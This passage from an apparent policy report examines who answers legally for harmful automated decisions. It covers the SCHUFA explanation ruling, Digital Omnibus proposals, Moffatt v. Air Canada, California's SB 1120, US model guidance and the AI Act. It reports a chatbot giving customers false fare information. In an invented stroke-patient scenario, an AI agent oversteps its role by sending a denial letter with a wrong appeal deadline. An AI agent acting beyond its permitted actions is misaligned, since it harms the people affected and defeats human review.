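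The CJEU held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that thinks this would expose a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

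This kind of explanation can expose a silent failure. Daniel, the invented borrower whose score came from a server with a stuck date, could have spotted the error if the bureau had told him what age it had used for his credit card. A reason picked from a drop-down menu, as at Earnest, would not meet the "actually applied" standard if the model had used something else.

A credit bureau can explain how it calculated a score of 647, but only the lender can explain why it refuses people below 660. A borrower may therefore need explanations from both companies to understand a refusal.

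### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would allow a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing, but only under conditions much like today's exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

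EU governments also preferred the existing structure. An April 2026 note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and clarifies the exception for contracts. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), explains that under this clarification a company could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

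That change would make it easier for a lender to defend an automatic refusal. It would do less for a credit bureau, which normally has no contract with the borrower.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects in February. For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply unchanged.

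### The company answers for its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal took a simpler approach in a case about the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but did not receive it.

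The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees.

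Air Canada never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used. The result would have been the same whether it was a language model or a script with prepared answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. Under this approach, the customer doesn't have to prove which component went wrong.

The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, for example by relying on contract terms it did not produce. Moffatt also had to show that the airline had been careless, so a company with good records of testing its chatbot might win a similar case. And the claim concerned a false statement that a customer relied on, so someone harmed when an agent deletes a file or withholds a payment would need a different legal claim.

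### A clinician must decide

Health insurance rules often require someone with particular qualifications to make coverage decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The Lokken lawsuit is partly about whether this kind of review was genuine.

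California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit about software. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health insurer uses to review medical necessity. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision reserved for a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional. It also may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group of patients, which would rule out treating a 17-day average as Walter's limit.

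The California law covers all software, so an insurer cannot avoid it by replacing a model with a list of codes. The law also lets software approve care on its own but not deny it, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can keep a patient from recovering.

The weakness is nominal review of the kind alleged at Cigna, which still produces a doctor's signature.

### A list of models, and what is missing from it

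US bank supervisors hold banks responsible for the models they use. In 2011 guidance, they told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and check vendor models as far as they could. The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 keeps the basic approach but excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing fast.

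So a bank following the guidance would list the credit score but might not list the knockout rule that decides who gets scored or the agent that acts on the result. Earnest's settlement was broader here, requiring the lender to list and test its knockout rules too. The guidance also gives customers no rights, so it helps them only if a validator finds the fault before it affects them.

US certification rules for medical-record software use different categories. The version the health department completed in 2023 has one for decision support based on medical evidence and another for predictive tools, which derive relationships from training data. Developers had to describe both, but in much more detail for predictive tools, including how they had trained and tested them. The SIRS rule would fall into the first category and Epic's sepsis score into the second. Michigan's threshold of 6 belongs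 to neither, because the hospital set it. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement to describe predictive tools.

### Shared duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant. This duty is the closest to the faults in this report's cases, since the program that prepares the inputs often belongs to the deployer.

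A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system, or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose, becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties in addition to its own.

The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. The high-risk duties therefore probably wouldn't apply to the model that froze Maria's payment.

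These duties do not apply yet. The Parliament and the governments agreed on a new timetable in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the governments gave their final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

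The definitions overlap unevenly:

| | Written rule | Learned model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if it alone makes a significant decision | Same | Same |
| *Moffatt* | Covered for what it tells customers | Same | Same, but its other actions are untested |
| California's SB 1120 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Mostly left out | Covered | Left out |
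| US health-IT certification (2023 version) | Evidence-based category | Predictive category | No category of its own |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Left out | Covered for listed uses | Covered for listed uses |

Laws that focus on the effect on a person cover all three columns, while laws that focus on the technology leave some out. A company can move a decision from a model into a written rule without changing the outcome, for example by turning the model's 20 most common reasons for refusal into 20 rules.

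### One denial under five approaches

Suppose Ingrid is in a rehabilitation clinic after a stroke, and her doctor asks her health insurer to cover 14 more days. (Ingrid, the companies and the figures are invented.) A vendor's model estimates the probability that a patient still needs a bed. The clinic recorded an earlier stroke of Ingrid's under a new code that the insurer's software doesn't recognise, so that record never reaches the model. The model returns 0.22, but it would have returned 0.61 with her full history.

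The insurer has a rule that marks any request that scores below 0.25 as unnecessary and passes it to an agent. The agent is supposed to prepare the file for a doctor. Instead it calls the program that sends letters, which accepts the call. The letter refuses the extra days and tells Ingrid that she has 10 days to appeal, when she has 60. She pays $7,000 for the extra days herself. By the time she feels well enough to appeal, she thinks it is too late.

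The five approaches come from different places and industries, but each can be applied as if it covered her:

| Approach | Who answers | What Ingrid gets |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | The insurer, and the vendor if the insurer relies heavily on its score | An explanation, a human review and a chance to contest the decision |
| *Moffatt* | The insurer, for the false deadline | Damages, if the error cost her a successful appeal |
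| A clinician must decide | The insurer, because no clinician did | A proper decision |
| Bank-style guidance | The insurer, to its supervisor | Nothing directly |
| AI Act | The vendor and the insurer, if the use is high-risk | Perhaps an explanation |

All five approaches can hold the insurer responsible, and none makes the software responsible for itself. But the AI Act might not apply, since deciding whether to pay for Ingrid's stay is neither risk assessment nor pricing in the usual sense. The SCHUFA approach might be the strictest, because a score like Ingrid's uses health data, and Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

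The approaches also differ in how easily the insurer could get around them. Suppose it adds a doctor who confirms each refusal in eight seconds. This provides the signature that a clinician rule requires, although a regulator could still argue that nobody considered Ingrid's individual circumstances. The signature matters less under the SCHUFA ruling. If the doctor confirms nearly every low score, the insurer is still drawing strongly on the score, and the vendor's calculation may still count as a decision.

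Responsibility for the unrecognised code is much less clear. The clinic changed its codes, the insurer's software dropped one without warning, and the vendor's model accepted a medical history that omitted a stroke. All three can say their part worked as designed. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the AI Act's duty on input data would fit if the Act applied, but neither law specifies who must notice when two companies' codes stop matching. Validating the vendor's model as banks do could also miss the fault, because the model gives good estimates when the history is complete.

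None of the five approaches clearly gives Ingrid a claim against the supplier of the language model inside the agent. The insurer might have a claim under its contract with the supplier, but the supplier could fairly reply that the insurer should not have given the agent access to the program that sends letters.

### Should whoever joins the parts answer for the result?

One solution is to make the company that combines the parts responsible to the person harmed, whichever part failed. Here that company is the insurer, which chose the vendor, set the threshold at 0.25 and decided what the agent could do. It is also the only company that can test the whole chain, for example by running an invented patient with two strokes through it. Ingrid could sue one company without having to prove whether the code, the score or the agent caused her loss. The insurer could then try to recover the money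 from the vendor, which it is much better placed to do than she is.

Incentives support this too, because an insurer that pays nothing for its wrongful refusals has little reason to look for them.

The best objection to holding only the company that combines the parts liable is that it may not be able to find a fault inside a part it bought. Suppose 50 insurers use a vendor's model, and each would have to spend $20,000 on tests to discover that it underestimates the needs of patients over 85. Together they would spend $1 million, while the vendor, which has the training data, could find the fault for $60,000. If only the insurers are liable, the vendor has less reason to spend that money, especially if its contracts cap what customers can recover.

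The SCHUFA ruling answers part of this objection by moving some duties back to the supplier, which has the information. The insurer could still owe Ingrid compensation for the whole result, while the vendor owed her an explanation of the score and owed the insurer accurate information about when the model fails. The insurer would then be responsible for the unrecognised code, which seems right because its software dropped the code and it could have raised an alarm when that happened.

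Under strict liability, a small company that combines software components may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A four-doctor clinic that connects a scheduling agent to its patient records can't test a language model, and one large claim could force it to close. Insurance could cover the claim, but an insurer would have trouble setting a price without records of how often such systems fail. Strict liability might also persuade cautious companies to keep an older system that makes more mistakes, because those mistakes are familiar.

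It can also be hard to say who connected the systems. Ingrid's insurer might hire a consultant to connect the score to the rule, and buy the agent as a feature of its claims software. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially changes a high-risk system becomes a provider, but this only partly resolves the question because connecting two systems doesn't necessarily change either of them.

An employee can also be held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for failures in complex systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident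 and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism was directed at operators and pilots who had been dealing with confusing automated systems.

Amazon's statement that "user error" caused its outage fits this pattern to some extent, since somebody had presumably set the engineer's permissions. A rule requiring a clinician to make the decision can create the same problem. Suppose the doctor at Ingrid's insurer has to sign 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If 3% are wrong, she signs about seven wrong refusals a day. Her name is on all of them, although the insurer set her workload and its software dropped the code that would have warned her.

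Ingrid needs somebody with the knowledge and authority to overrule the score, so removing the doctor would not help her. Making the insurer answer for the doctor's working conditions, as well as for her signature, would help. A regulator could ask how many files the doctor gets, how long she spends on them, whether she sees the records the model lacked, and whether her managers penalise her for disagreeing with the model.
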